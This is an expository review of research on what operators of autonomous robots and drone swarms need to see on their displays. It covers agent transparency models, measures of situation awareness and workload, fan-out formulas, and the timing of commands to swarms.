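# What operators need to see when they supervise autonomous robots and robot swarms

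## Supervising robots through a screen: the problem and the terms

Autonomous robots sense, plan and act for themselves. The person who supervises them, called the operator, gives them goals and steps in when something goes wrong. Operators usually watch the robots through a screen, often from far away, and may supervise a single uncrewed vehicle or several hundred drones.

*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which one operator watches a map with four groups of 200 drones each. Each group searches the ground within 500 metres of its hub, compares the targets it finds and moves the hub to the best one. The operator has to keep two groups from settling on the same target. If a group slows down, its drones may be split between two targets of similar value, may have lost contact with one another, or may favour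 a target that a neighbouring group is about to take. Each case calls for a different response, but all three could look much the same on a map that shows only positions.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) describes a human who specifies goals and constraints, typically as rules that pair a sensed pattern with an action, and a robot that then carries out the task with its own sensors, memory and motors. Sheridan compares the human's role to managing a human subordinate.

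Teleoperation, or remote driving, differs from supervision. *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots* (Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova, 2013) quotes Sheridan's classic definition of it as "direct and continuous control". The robot follows the driver's hand movements after whatever delay the radio link adds. Even a small delay can make the robot oscillate, because the driver is correcting errors that have already changed. Supervisory control avoids this problem because the robot makes the fast corrections itself.

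The drawback is that the operator no longer feels those corrections. A driver notices a vehicle pulling to one side, but a supervisor learns of it only if the robot reports it and the screen shows it. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, lists what the robot should send back: accomplishments, difficulties, concerns and, on request, raw sensor data. This list is a rough specification for a display. Sheridan also notes that a single command station can supervise many robots. The number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance, called fan-out, varies greatly with the task.

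### One robot, a fleet and a swarm

A single robot has one plan, stored in one place, so software can in principle read the current goal from the robot's memory and show it on the screen. The same is true of a centrally planned fleet, although there is more to display. In a drone light show, for example, one program works out every drone's path, so the plan for the whole fleet exists somewhere as a file. Confusingly, people often call such a fleet a swarm.

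In a true swarm, the robots coordinate mainly through local rules. Roundtree and colleagues describe the basic rules, which engineers took from fish and birds. Each robot moves away from neighbours that are too close, stays near the rest, and turns the way they turn. Because each robot responds to what it can sense nearby, the whole group can turn left without any robot having an instruction for the group to do so.

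Other designs copy honeybees looking for a new nest. Scouts return to the hub, report the sites they have found and win support for them, until enough of the group agrees on one site. Until then, there is no decision to display. The nearest thing to an intention is a tally of the support for each site, which software must compute from the states of 200 machines, some of them out of contact. This makes a swarm harder for an operator to understand than a fleet of the same size.

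Decentralisation also makes swarms attractive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, name robustness and scalability as the benefits, but add that safety-critical uses typically still require a human for oversight, ethical judgement and high-level control. Robots may also fail, leave or join during a mission, so even the number of dots on the operator's screen may change.

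### Seeing into the machine and seeing through it

The usual name for the remedy is transparency, but the word has two nearly opposite meanings. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call them "seeing through" and "seeing into". When operators see through an interface, they stop noticing the robot. Someone steering a remote arm with low delay and an immersive view, for example, handles the distant object as if no robot stood in between. An interface that lets operators see into the robot draws attention to it by showing what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

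The first meaning of transparency, seeing through the system, suits remote driving, but supervision calls for the second, which the rest of this discussion uses. A perfect video feed from the leading drone would meet the first standard without showing the operator why the group had slowed. The most widely used scheme, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, sorts the information into current state and goals, reasoning, and projected outcomes. For groups of robots, Roundtree and colleagues also include members' roles and interactions.

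### Situation awareness

Transparency is supposed to improve situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews and found that all of them referred to a three-level definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley: perceiving the relevant information, comprehending it, and projecting what will change. In the drone scene, the operator perceives that a group has slowed, comprehends that its support is split, and projects that the neighbouring group will reach the target first. An operator can manage the first level and still fail at the other two.

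Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a single thing. A critic whom Moens and colleagues quote called it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities", and others locate it in the whole system of people and displays. The dispute matters in practice because different instruments measure different parts of it.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) has the most evidence behind it of any measure of situation awareness. The experimenter freezes a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter then scores the answers against those of experts who have full knowledge of the situation. According to Moens and colleagues, SAGAT detected the difference that researchers expected between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used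 it as intended. These percentages assume that the expected difference existed, but SAGAT's record is still better than that of the alternatives.

SAGAT's main drawback is that it freezes the task to ask questions, which can't be done with real drones in flight. Experimenters must also write new questions for each task, after analyzing in detail what the task requires. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze by asking questions while the task runs and the displays stay visible, and it records how long the answers take. SPAM detected expected differences in 64% of cases, less often than SAGAT, and its scores partly reflect workload. In six of 15 studies, SPAM's questions harmed performance or raised workload.

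Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier but much less informative. Most studies find no significant correlation between SAGAT and the most common self-rating, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Operators cannot report what they do not know they have missed, and those whose mission went well tend to rate their awareness too highly. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention an experiment in which transparency improved awareness as measured by SAGAT but had no effect on SART ratings. A finding of "no effect on situation awareness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure the researchers used.

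Eye trackers continuously record where the operator looks, without requiring the operator to answer questions. These data help measure perception but hardly measure comprehension. Ten studies in the reviews that Moens and colleagues collected compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation.

### Workload

Workload is the share of an operator's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. The standard measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA describes as a weighted average of ratings on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time demand, the operator's own performance, effort, and frustration. Operators fill it in during a task or immediately afterwards. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies that had used or reviewed it.

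A score is hard to interpret on its own. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* compares 19 articles on a battery of simulated flight tasks and gives a mean score of 25.3 for the easy versions and 62.8 for the hard ones. But easy tasks scored anywhere from 10 to 56 and hard tasks from 45 to 77, so a score of 50 could come from either. It is therefore sounder to compare scores between conditions within one experiment.

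It is also unclear what people are rating. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, a more transparent display raised the total rating, mainly because participants rated physical demand higher. The experimenters suggested that participants may have counted reading the extra text as physical effort. Matthews (2019) suggests that such ratings may reflect how operators see themselves and be only loosely related to brain activity. Because operators rate a task in retrospect, Hunt and colleagues consider the ratings unsuitable for a system that should adapt while the operator is working.

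For that purpose, researchers have tried physiological sensors that measure electrical activity in the brain (electroencephalography, or EEG), heart rate variability, and pupil size. These signals arrive in real time, but their meaning is uncertain. Moens and colleagues report that in two of three studies, heart rate was higher with displays associated with better situation awareness. Because heart rate is also associated with workload, a faster pulse could mean that an operator understands more or is struggling. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* concludes more generally that a credible measurement does not necessarily identify a psychological state, let alone justify a machine's intervention.

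### The automation conundrum

The case for showing operators more starts with what van de Merwe and colleagues call the automation conundrum. The more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively when it matters. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that found the same pattern. As machines took over more of a task, workload fell and routine performance improved, but situation awareness and the ability to take over after a failure got worse.

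One explanation is that operators are behaving sensibly. In the models of monitoring described in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people take in information according to its expected value and the effort needed to get it. If a robot almost never fails, checking its status is almost never worth the effort. On this account, telling operators to be more vigilant will not help much, and a designer would do better to make the information more useful or easier to take in. Research on complacency, the habit of checking automation too seldom, offers some support for this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when operators get no explanation of the machine's behaviour.

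The cognitive scientist Donald Norman had made a related argument decades earlier in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), where he attributed many accidents to poor feedback rather than to automation itself. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman thinks that a first officer flying by hand would at some point have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

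Norman's argument rests on a few cases and a thought experiment, so we cannot use it to estimate how many accidents better feedback would prevent. The autopilot worked by turning the same control wheel that the pilots use, so the evidence of trouble was in front of the crew, but nobody attended to it. Putting a fact on the display is therefore not enough. Norman also criticizes the obvious fix, an alarm on every instrument, because unreliable alarms multiply and cause problems of their own.

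More information also gives the operator more to read, and reading draws on the same limited mental capacity as the rest of the job. A single status line for each drone in the opening scene would add up to 800 lines. But an operator who can see the reasons for a robot's actions does not have to reconstruct them from memory and guesswork, which could make the work easier. Van de Merwe and colleagues set out both arguments, and neither is obviously stronger in the abstract.

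Each kind of evidence about what operators need to see covers only part of the question. Theorists can work out what an operator needs to know for a given task and how many robots one person could follow, though people may not behave as the theory assumes. Engineers who build working systems can establish whether software can extract a swarm's state and reasons quickly enough to be useful. Researchers need controlled experiments to find out how a display affects awareness, workload and decisions, but 12 of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used people who were not experts in the task, typically students or local residents. Field exercises can show whether a display works with real machines, weather and radio links, though with much less control over conditions. Accident investigators can reconstruct what was on the screen when a supervisor missed something, but only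 for operations that ended badly. Operators, outside experts and standards bodies can say what they want a display to show, but that may not be what improves performance.

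## Theory: which information an operator needs

A robot could report every sensor reading, every route it rejected and every estimate of its own error, which is far more than any operator could read. Theorists have tried to work out which of this information an operator needs. Their main schemes date from 2013 and 2014, and the worked examples cover single robots or small teams of vehicles. Later researchers have tried to adapt these schemes to swarms, which has proved harder than just adding more kinds of information.

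### The SAT model

Researchers used the SAT model to design displays in eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, more than any other scheme. The model comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. In this literature, an agent is a robot or a planning program that pursues goals on its own.

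The model's three levels follow Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as fuel, terrain or no-fly zones. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty in its predictions. Chen and colleagues also drew on a framework from AI research that describes an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions. In that framework these belong to a single agent, which matters when the robots form a swarm.

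Suppose that a drone carrying medicine to a field hospital leaves its planned route. A display built on the model might show these messages:

- Level 1: Drone 4 has left its route and is flying east along the river. Its destination is still the field hospital.
- Level 2: The wind over the ridge exceeds the drone's limit. The river route is the shortest one that avoids the ridge.
- Level 3: Drone 4 should arrive at 14:12, nine minutes late, with 15 to 20 percent of its battery left. The wind forecast is two hours old.

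An operator who sees only the Level 1 message can't tell a sensible detour from a navigation fault, and may order the drone back over the ridge. Adding the reason lets the operator check it against outside knowledge, such as a radio call from a crew on the ridge reporting calm air. The forecast shows whether the detour matters. If the hospital needs the medicine by 14:05, the operator has to find another way to deliver it.

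In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues instead call the levels of SAT "simply different aspects" of transparency. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. The drone's operator would then see a single line, "Flying round by the river, nine minutes late."

They also wanted transparency to produce calibrated trust, where the operator accepts the agent's suggestions when they are correct and overrides them when they are wrong. They did not expect it to make operators trust robots more, since an operator who learns that a robot is unreliable should trust it less. A display that merely raises trust therefore does not meet their goal.

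Uncertainty fits awkwardly into the three levels. The 2014 definition attaches it to predictions, at Level 3, but a drone's current position or the condition of its wind sensor can also be uncertain. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a display for a robotic mule that carries an infantry squad's supplies. Its designers drew a halo around some map icons to show that the robot's information about its present surroundings was uncertain. Experimenters have since often treated uncertainty as a separate addition to the levels, labelled "+U".

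Expressing uncertainty is also difficult. Chen and colleagues note that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same change written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks fivefold. They suggest ranges or graphics, such as a wider margin around a less certain flight path, but concede that it isn't clear from the research which form is best.

### What the robot should know about the human

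The 2014 version of SAT describes information that flows one way, from agent to operator. By 2018 Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues thought this was too little for robots that share decisions with people. In their revised version, the Dynamic SAT model, the human and the agent tell each other their goals, reasoning and projections, and who is responsible for which task. The operator can change the plan, question the agent's reasoning or correct a forecast. In the drone example, the operator could pass on the crew's report that the ridge is calm, and the drone could drop the wind constraint and plan again.

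The revised model also links the three levels in loops. In an example from Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, an autonomous vehicle has to visit a tree and then a sign. Its choice of the tree determines which obstacles matter and what it predicts. On the way to the sign it gets stuck in mud, its prediction fails, and it adopts the new goal of getting out. A display therefore has to update all three levels together, or the operator may see the new goal beside the reason for the old one.

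Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, had already argued for two-way transparency, with a finer division of the content. On his account a robot should convey four things about itself and its world:

- its purpose, including when it might override a human order
- its current task, progress, capabilities and errors
- how it analyses data to reach decisions
- what it understands about terrain, weather, threats and time limits

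Lyons illustrates the task information with a search robot that hovers over one spot. The hovering makes sense to an operator who knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but looks like a fault to one who believes that it is returning to base. His example for the analysis is a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take more direct control after learning that someone has compromised the ground sensors.

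The robot should also convey how it understands the division of labour, including how much autonomy it currently has, and its estimate of the operator's mental, emotional and physical state. With that estimate, it could offer to take over more work when the operator is overloaded. The estimate would be hard to make well because heart rate and similar signals are ambiguous.

Lyons proposes that operators learn a robot's purpose and methods of analysis mainly through training, which leaves the display for what changes during a mission. He therefore warns against relying too much on studies in which novices encounter a robot only briefly. Novices lack the background that real operators would have, so a display they need might be redundant for a trained crew.

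### Observability, predictability and directability

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) name three requirements for the work that people and robots do together. Observability means letting others see the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment. Predictability means acting predictably enough that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own. Directability means being able to direct others and to accept direction from them. All three apply to the human as well as the robot.

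The original SAT levels leave out directability. An operator who can see the drone's reason for its detour but cannot correct it is better informed but no more effective. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on human-swarm teams in crisis management, describes a related "transparency fallacy", in which a dashboard can satisfy a formal demand for explanation by showing confidence scores and reasons, while operators still have no real means to check or correct the machine's classification.

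Johnson and colleagues also offer a procedure for deciding what to show. The designer breaks the task into parts and lists the knowledge, skills and resources each part requires. The designer then colours a table to record, for each item, how well the robot can manage alone and whether a human could help. A robot that only sometimes recognises a coffee mug gets yellow, for less than perfect reliability, and a person who could identify the mug gets yellow as a possible helper. The person therefore needs the camera image. The aim is to provide just enough observability, predictability and directability to support the chosen cooperation, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

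This gives designers a principled reason to leave information out, but they could leave out something the operator needs. An operator can't help a drone hold its altitude from second to second, so a designer might omit the autopilot's small corrections. In the China Airlines case that Norman discussed, though, the autopilot's growing corrections were the sign that an engine was failing. A designer would have to analyse failures as well as normal operation to see why the corrections belong on the display.

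### Adapting the schemes to swarms

*Transparency* (Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams, 2019) examines what happens when designers apply criteria from other human-machine systems to swarms. Earlier research on swarm transparency assumed perfect communication. The paper gives three reasons why real systems will fall short of this: people can't process reports from so many individual robots, group behaviour emerges differently in different environments, and radio links have limited bandwidth.

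They also collected the factors that affect transparency or depend on it. Roundtree and colleagues later used some of these factors in a map, with arrows between them. Seven connect directly to transparency: explainability, usability, performance, information, understanding, observability and directability. The first three have the most arrows. Observability and directability, which are central for Johnson and colleagues, have few. Timing and quantity of information appear as indirect factors.

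The number of arrows shows how researchers have connected the concepts, but not which factor helps operators most. The place of performance on the map is also a problem, because if good performance is part of what makes a system transparent, the claim that transparency improves performance is partly true by definition. To test that claim, researchers have to define the transparent display by its content and measure performance separately.

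*Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture* (Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues, 2021) treats transparency as the overarching concept and places interpretability, explainability and predictability beneath it. These three concern whether a person can understand what the swarm reports, learn why it behaves as it does and anticipate what it will do. This scheme overlaps considerably with SAT, although the match is loose. Like SAT, the paper presents transparency as a contributor to situation awareness.

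Neither the map nor the architecture removes a difficulty that appears as soon as a designer tries to write the messages. Suppose that 200 drones are searching a valley under local rules and that, at a tall rock, the swarm splits in two. The messages might read:

- Level 1: The swarm has split. 118 drones are heading north-west and 74 north-east. Eight are not reporting.
- Level 2: The rock blocked contact between the drones on either side.
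- Level 3: The two groups will probably rejoin beyond the rock within four minutes.

The Level 1 message gives positions and headings but no goal, and it's unclear whose goal it should give. The operator's goal is to search the valley. Each drone is only following its neighbours, and none has the goal of going north-west. Software could infer a destination for each group from its heading, but labelling that guess a goal would mislead the operator. Whether the swarm has "split" also depends on how wide a gap the designer counts as a separation.

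Explaining why the drones turned is harder still. Each drone turned because its neighbours turned, so 192 individual explanations could all be true but useless to the operator. No drone stores the useful explanation, that the rock blocked contact, so software has to infer it from the drones' positions and messages, and may get it wrong.

No drone has a forecast for the whole group either. Software would have to produce one by simulating the swarm from its present state, and because eight drones are missing from the data, uncertainty about that state carries over into the prediction. The designer can treat the swarm as one agent, which keeps messages short but makes them partly inaccurate, or as 200 agents, which makes them accurate but too long to read. SAT has no rule for choosing between these options. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also notes that some transparency measures, used alone,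 may not reveal distributed coordination or emergent behaviour.

### How well the models hold up

Even for a single robot, the models list kinds of content but leave most other design decisions open, including how many reasons to give, when to give them and in what form. Chen and colleagues suggest some forms, such as larger icons for vehicles that can reach a target sooner, but these suggestions come from research on visual displays, not from the three levels. They also warn that more information is likely to raise workload. The 2026 crisis-management paper recommends explanations that are selective, suited to the person's role and delivered just in time. This advice is sensible, but a designer still has to work out how to apply it to a given task.

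The boundaries between levels are also loose, even in the original text. Chen and colleagues list an agent's past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. They place a display for lost radio contact under Level 2. This display would show where contact ended, where the vehicle was going, where it is now programmed to go and where it will go once contact returns. Most of that information is about state, plans or projections, which belong to the other levels.

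Experiments that use SAT to set their display levels have put different information at the same level, so a finding that "Level 3 helped" can refer to quite different displays. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) compared the displays in the early studies, including those of three research groups that used SAT. All three tested a display that showed the agent's reasons, but they differed in what they added next. Mercado and colleagues added statements of uncertainty, such as a warning that fog might affect speed. Selkowitz and colleagues added an icon for the predicted use of resources, and Stowers and colleagues added the projected success of each plan. Both of these groups added uncertainty only in a further step. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that even the Level 1 display in Selkowitz's experiment included the strongest influence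 on the robot's reasoning, which sounds like Level 2 information.

In these experiments, each richer display also included everything in the simpler one. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a particular kind of information from the effect of having more information. None of the displays that Bhaskara describes shows the forecast without the reasons, although Chen and colleagues had proposed that combination for urgent decisions.

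In 2020, Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi and Greg Jamieson reviewed the evidence for SAT, its dynamic version, Lyons's model and the coactive model. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that the two judged the validation largely incomplete or inconclusive, partly because researchers had interpreted the SAT levels differently. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* describes a later pooled analysis of ten studies, which could not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. That result applies to transparency in general rather than to any one model.

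The models can reasonably be defended as design checklists, which nobody should expect an experiment to prove true. Chen and colleagues presented SAT partly in this way, as a means of determining which kinds of visualization an interface should include. A designer who works through the levels for the medicine drone will notice that a map with a position and a battery gauge gives no reason for the detour and no arrival time. For the swarm, the same exercise exposes the missing group goal and the inferred reason, which the designer can then at least mark as inferences. But completing the checklist does not show that operators will understand the display or make better decisions with it, and a designer who claims either still has to test the display on the task.

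## Theory: how many robots one person can follow, and when to intervene

The SAT levels set no limit on how much a display should show, but an operator with several robots has limited time to read, because the other robots go unattended while the operator reads about one. Engineers use a short formula to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle. The formula works best for robots that do separate jobs. In a swarm, one command can reach every robot, and the operator can do harm by giving the next command too soon.

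### The fan-out formula

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, build the formula from two averages. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, which the designer chooses. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring the robot back to its best performance. After dealing with one robot, the operator has NT seconds before it needs attention again. That is enough time to deal with NT/IT other robots. Adding the first robot gives:

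fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Olsen and Goodrich derive the same result differently in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Each robot takes up IT/(IT + NT) of the operator's time, and fan-out is one divided by that share. A car needs almost constant attention, so its share is close to one and one person can't drive two at once.

A more transparent display could lower or raise fan-out, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each drone can go unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time. Fan-out is 60/15 + 1, or 5. The designer then adds each drone's reasons and forecast to the screen, which take ten more seconds to read. If nothing else changes, fan-out falls to 60/25 + 1, or 3.4, and the operator can keep up with only three drones. But if the added understanding lets the operator leave each drone for 120 seconds, fan-out rises to 120/25 + 1, or 5.8. To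 keep fan-out at 5, neglect time has to rise to 100 seconds, because interaction time has gone up by two thirds and neglect time must rise by the same proportion.

The longer neglect time is a real gain only if the drones could already fly unattended for 120 seconds and the operator had been checking them too early. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, saw such early checking with simulated search robots. When they first measured neglect time by letting robots run alone, the times were consistently longer than operators allowed in practice. Videotapes showed operators steering robots away from dead ends in advance, and setting short goals because they didn't trust the robots with small obstacles. Displaying a robot's planned route around an obstacle might reduce some of this checking. But if a drone needs help after 60 seconds, a reassuring display that keeps the operator away for 120 seconds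 leaves it in trouble for a minute.

The extra ten seconds is also a net figure. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what it was doing, working out the problem and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command takes little of this time. An explanation reduces interaction time if it saves more time on recall and problem-solving than it takes to read.

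The formula gives an upper limit, since an operator with five such drones would be busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A 70 percent limit would reduce the operator's capacity in the first example from five drones to 3.5. Olsen and Wood also expect interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because a larger group takes longer to look over.

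### Waiting and lost awareness

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add the time that robots spend waiting (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and not noticed the problem. To estimate these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each person used one of four displays:

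- a table of scheduled times
- a timeline with the same information
- a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds

Robots waited an average of 264 seconds when operators failed to notice a problem, compared with 35 seconds when they waited in the queue. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier sessions into the formula, predicted fan-out fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The smallest drop came with the software that fired automatically, and it occurred mainly because operators still failed to notice problems.

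Operators with the recommending display struggled most in the busier sessions. They kept adjusting the schedule to remove the busy periods that the software predicted, and lost track of drones that needed help. So extra information can lengthen the waits even when accurate and relevant. But the comparison between displays is weak evidence, because only three people used each one. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred lost awareness from inactivity, so an operator who was thinking about a drone's problem might have counted as unaware. And every participant had four drones, so the fan-out figures are calculations that nobody tested with more drones.

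A more transparent display can also raise fan-out by shortening the time drones wait for help. In the invented example, suppose that drones with the plain display wait an average of 25 seconds each time they need help. Fan-out is then 60/(15 + 25) + 1, or 2.5. If the richer display adds ten seconds of reading but makes trouble so obvious that the wait drops to five seconds, fan-out rises to 60/(25 + 5) + 1, or 3, even though neglect time is unchanged.

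### What an experiment would have to measure

To tell which of these cases applies to a real display, an experimenter would have to measure interaction time, including reading time, with and without the added information. They would also need to record how long operators leave each robot alone, how well it performs during that time, and how long it waits for help, separating waits caused by unnoticed problems from waits in a queue. Questionnaires about trust or workload can't provide these measurements.

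Crandall and colleagues measured how a simulated robot's performance fell when its operator was busy with something else. Forty students guided the robot through mazes, then had to leave it for a set time to solve arithmetic problems or guide a second robot. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a series of waypoints was still working at about 40 percent of its capacity, while robots that needed steering, or a new instruction at every junction, were at or near zero.

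Interaction time is harder to measure because the operator spends much of it thinking. Olsen and Wood therefore suggest giving the operator more robots than anyone could handle and counting how many are active on average. Dividing the average time that a robot stays active after a command by this count gives an index of interaction effort. The index is enough to compare two displays, although it isn't a time in seconds.

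### Why swarms don't fit the formula

The formula assumes that robots work independently. Crandall and colleagues tested it when they don't, with 24 people who each managed three robots that could collect any of three goals. In simple mazes, the predicted completion times were close to the observed ones. In complex mazes with robots that needed frequent instructions, people finished much faster than predicted because they spread the robots out and used whichever one was nearest to a new goal. The robots were interchangeable, so leaving one idle caused little delay.

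A swarm departs further from the assumption. Each robot's movement depends on its neighbours, and the operator can often instruct all of them at once, so it makes little sense to add up an interaction time for each robot. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, instead classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, n. They borrow the notation that computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms:

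- Constant effort, O(1): the operator draws a search area on a map, and the robots divide it up themselves. The command is the same for ten robots or a thousand.
- Proportional effort, O(n): each robot searches its own area and needs its own instructions. The fan-out formula belongs here.
- Effort that grows faster than the number of robots, O(>n): the operator has to coordinate robots that are pushing a box together, and each added robot affects what the others must do.

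Swarm designers aim to keep the operator's effort constant as the swarm grows. Hunt and colleagues call this goal scale invariance, meaning that the interface hides the detail of individual robots so that an operator can manage a swarm of any size. They add that operators often still need that detail, for instance to diagnose a fault. An operator may therefore be able to command 200 drones with one click but still have to check them one by one when something goes wrong. Effort also grows when the operator splits the swarm into groups. Fan-out then applies to groups instead of robots, as long as the groups do not interfere with one another.

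### Selection and beacons

An experiment on foraging swarms shows that constant command effort does not guarantee constant performance. In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues (2013) asked 32 people to guide 50 to 200 simulated robots that collected information from targets appearing around a map. They compared two control methods. With selection, the operator drew a box around some robots and gave them a behaviour, such as spreading out or moving to a point. With beacons, the operator placed a marker on the map, and any robot that came within its range switched to the marker's behaviour.

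Operators controlling 100 robots scored an average of 779 points with selection and 627 with beacons. They gave more commands per mission with selection (56, compared with 39 for beacons), but each command affected about 10 robots, compared with 30 for beacons. Beacons stay in place and keep capturing robots that wander past, including some the operator would have preferred to leave alone.

Scores fell with both methods as swarms grew, by about eight points per ten added robots for selection and about 15 for beacons. The robots in larger swarms were weaker, to keep total capability similar, and a simple autonomous program scored about the same at every size. The decline therefore probably came from the difficulty of instructing more robots. Operators did not give more commands as the swarm grew, but each command reached more robots, which kept the effort constant and made control less precise.

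### Neglect benevolence

The fan-out formula also assumes that a robot does worse the longer the operator ignores it. A swarm may do better for a while, because it needs time to settle after a command. Researchers call this neglect benevolence. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, studied it in a simulated swarm of 40 robots, where it arises as follows:

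1. The operator orders a new heading. Each robot misjudges its own orientation, so the robots set off in different directions.
2. Every two seconds, each robot turns to the average heading of itself and the neighbours it can sense within four metres. After several rounds, a connected group moves the same way.
3. If the operator orders another heading before then, every robot starts again with a fresh error. Some robots have already drifted out of range of their neighbours, so agreement takes longer, and the swarm may break into groups that no longer influence one another.

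In the experiment, 21 people guided this swarm in search of 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together, so a scattered swarm was of little use. Each person worked once without delay, once with a ten-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay and a predictive display, which projected each robot's position forward from its current speed and heading.

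| Condition | Targets found | Commands given | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

People who had to wait for feedback gave fewer commands, and their swarms held together better, as measured by connectivity (how well the robots are linked to their neighbours). This supports only the claim that waiting helps a swarm hold together, although Walker and colleagues take it as considerable support for neglect benevolence. People found the most targets in the condition where they gave the most commands. The delay also gave operators an outdated picture, which could have cancelled out any benefit of waiting. A cleaner test would impose a pause between commands while keeping the display live. The later survey by Kolling and colleagues overstates the result when it reports that operators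 who gave frequent commands performed worse.

Operators also had a command that pulled stray robots back towards the swarm and pushed crowded ones apart. Operators who used it frequently had better-connected swarms but larger heading errors, because moving together and apart disturbed the robots' estimates of where their neighbours were going. Those who rarely used it let the headings settle but covered less ground. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

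Other results suggest that the right amount of intervention depends on the task, and that waiting is not always best. Roundtree and colleagues describe an experiment in which a swarm needed human help to get through cluttered spaces, but did worse when operators intervened so much that its own dispersal program could not work. In the foraging experiment, by contrast, people who gave more commands by selection tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.79 for 200 robots.

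### When to give the next command

In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues formally define neglect benevolence, prove that it occurs in a class of linear systems, and give an algorithm for the best time to intervene. In a linear system, the rate of change is proportional to quantities such as the distance still to go.

Waiting to intervene can save time, as a made-up example with one robot shows. The robot's speed in metres per second is always a tenth of its remaining distance in metres, and its momentum is ignored. It starts at 0 metres with a goal at 10 metres, but the operator now wants it at 5. If the operator changes the goal immediately, the robot slows as it approaches and takes 39 seconds to come within ten centimetres of the new goal. If the operator instead waits seven seconds, the robot is passing the 5-metre mark, and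 changing the goal then stops it there. Waiting until it has almost reached 10 metres and then calling it back would take about 85 seconds in total. The best time to intervene is therefore well before the robot has settled.

In an experiment reported in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants learned to approximate the best time to send a swarm to a new formation while it was still moving into another, so that it would reach the new one as early as possible. Displays that showed the consensus variables, the quantities on which the robots were converging, could improve their performance.

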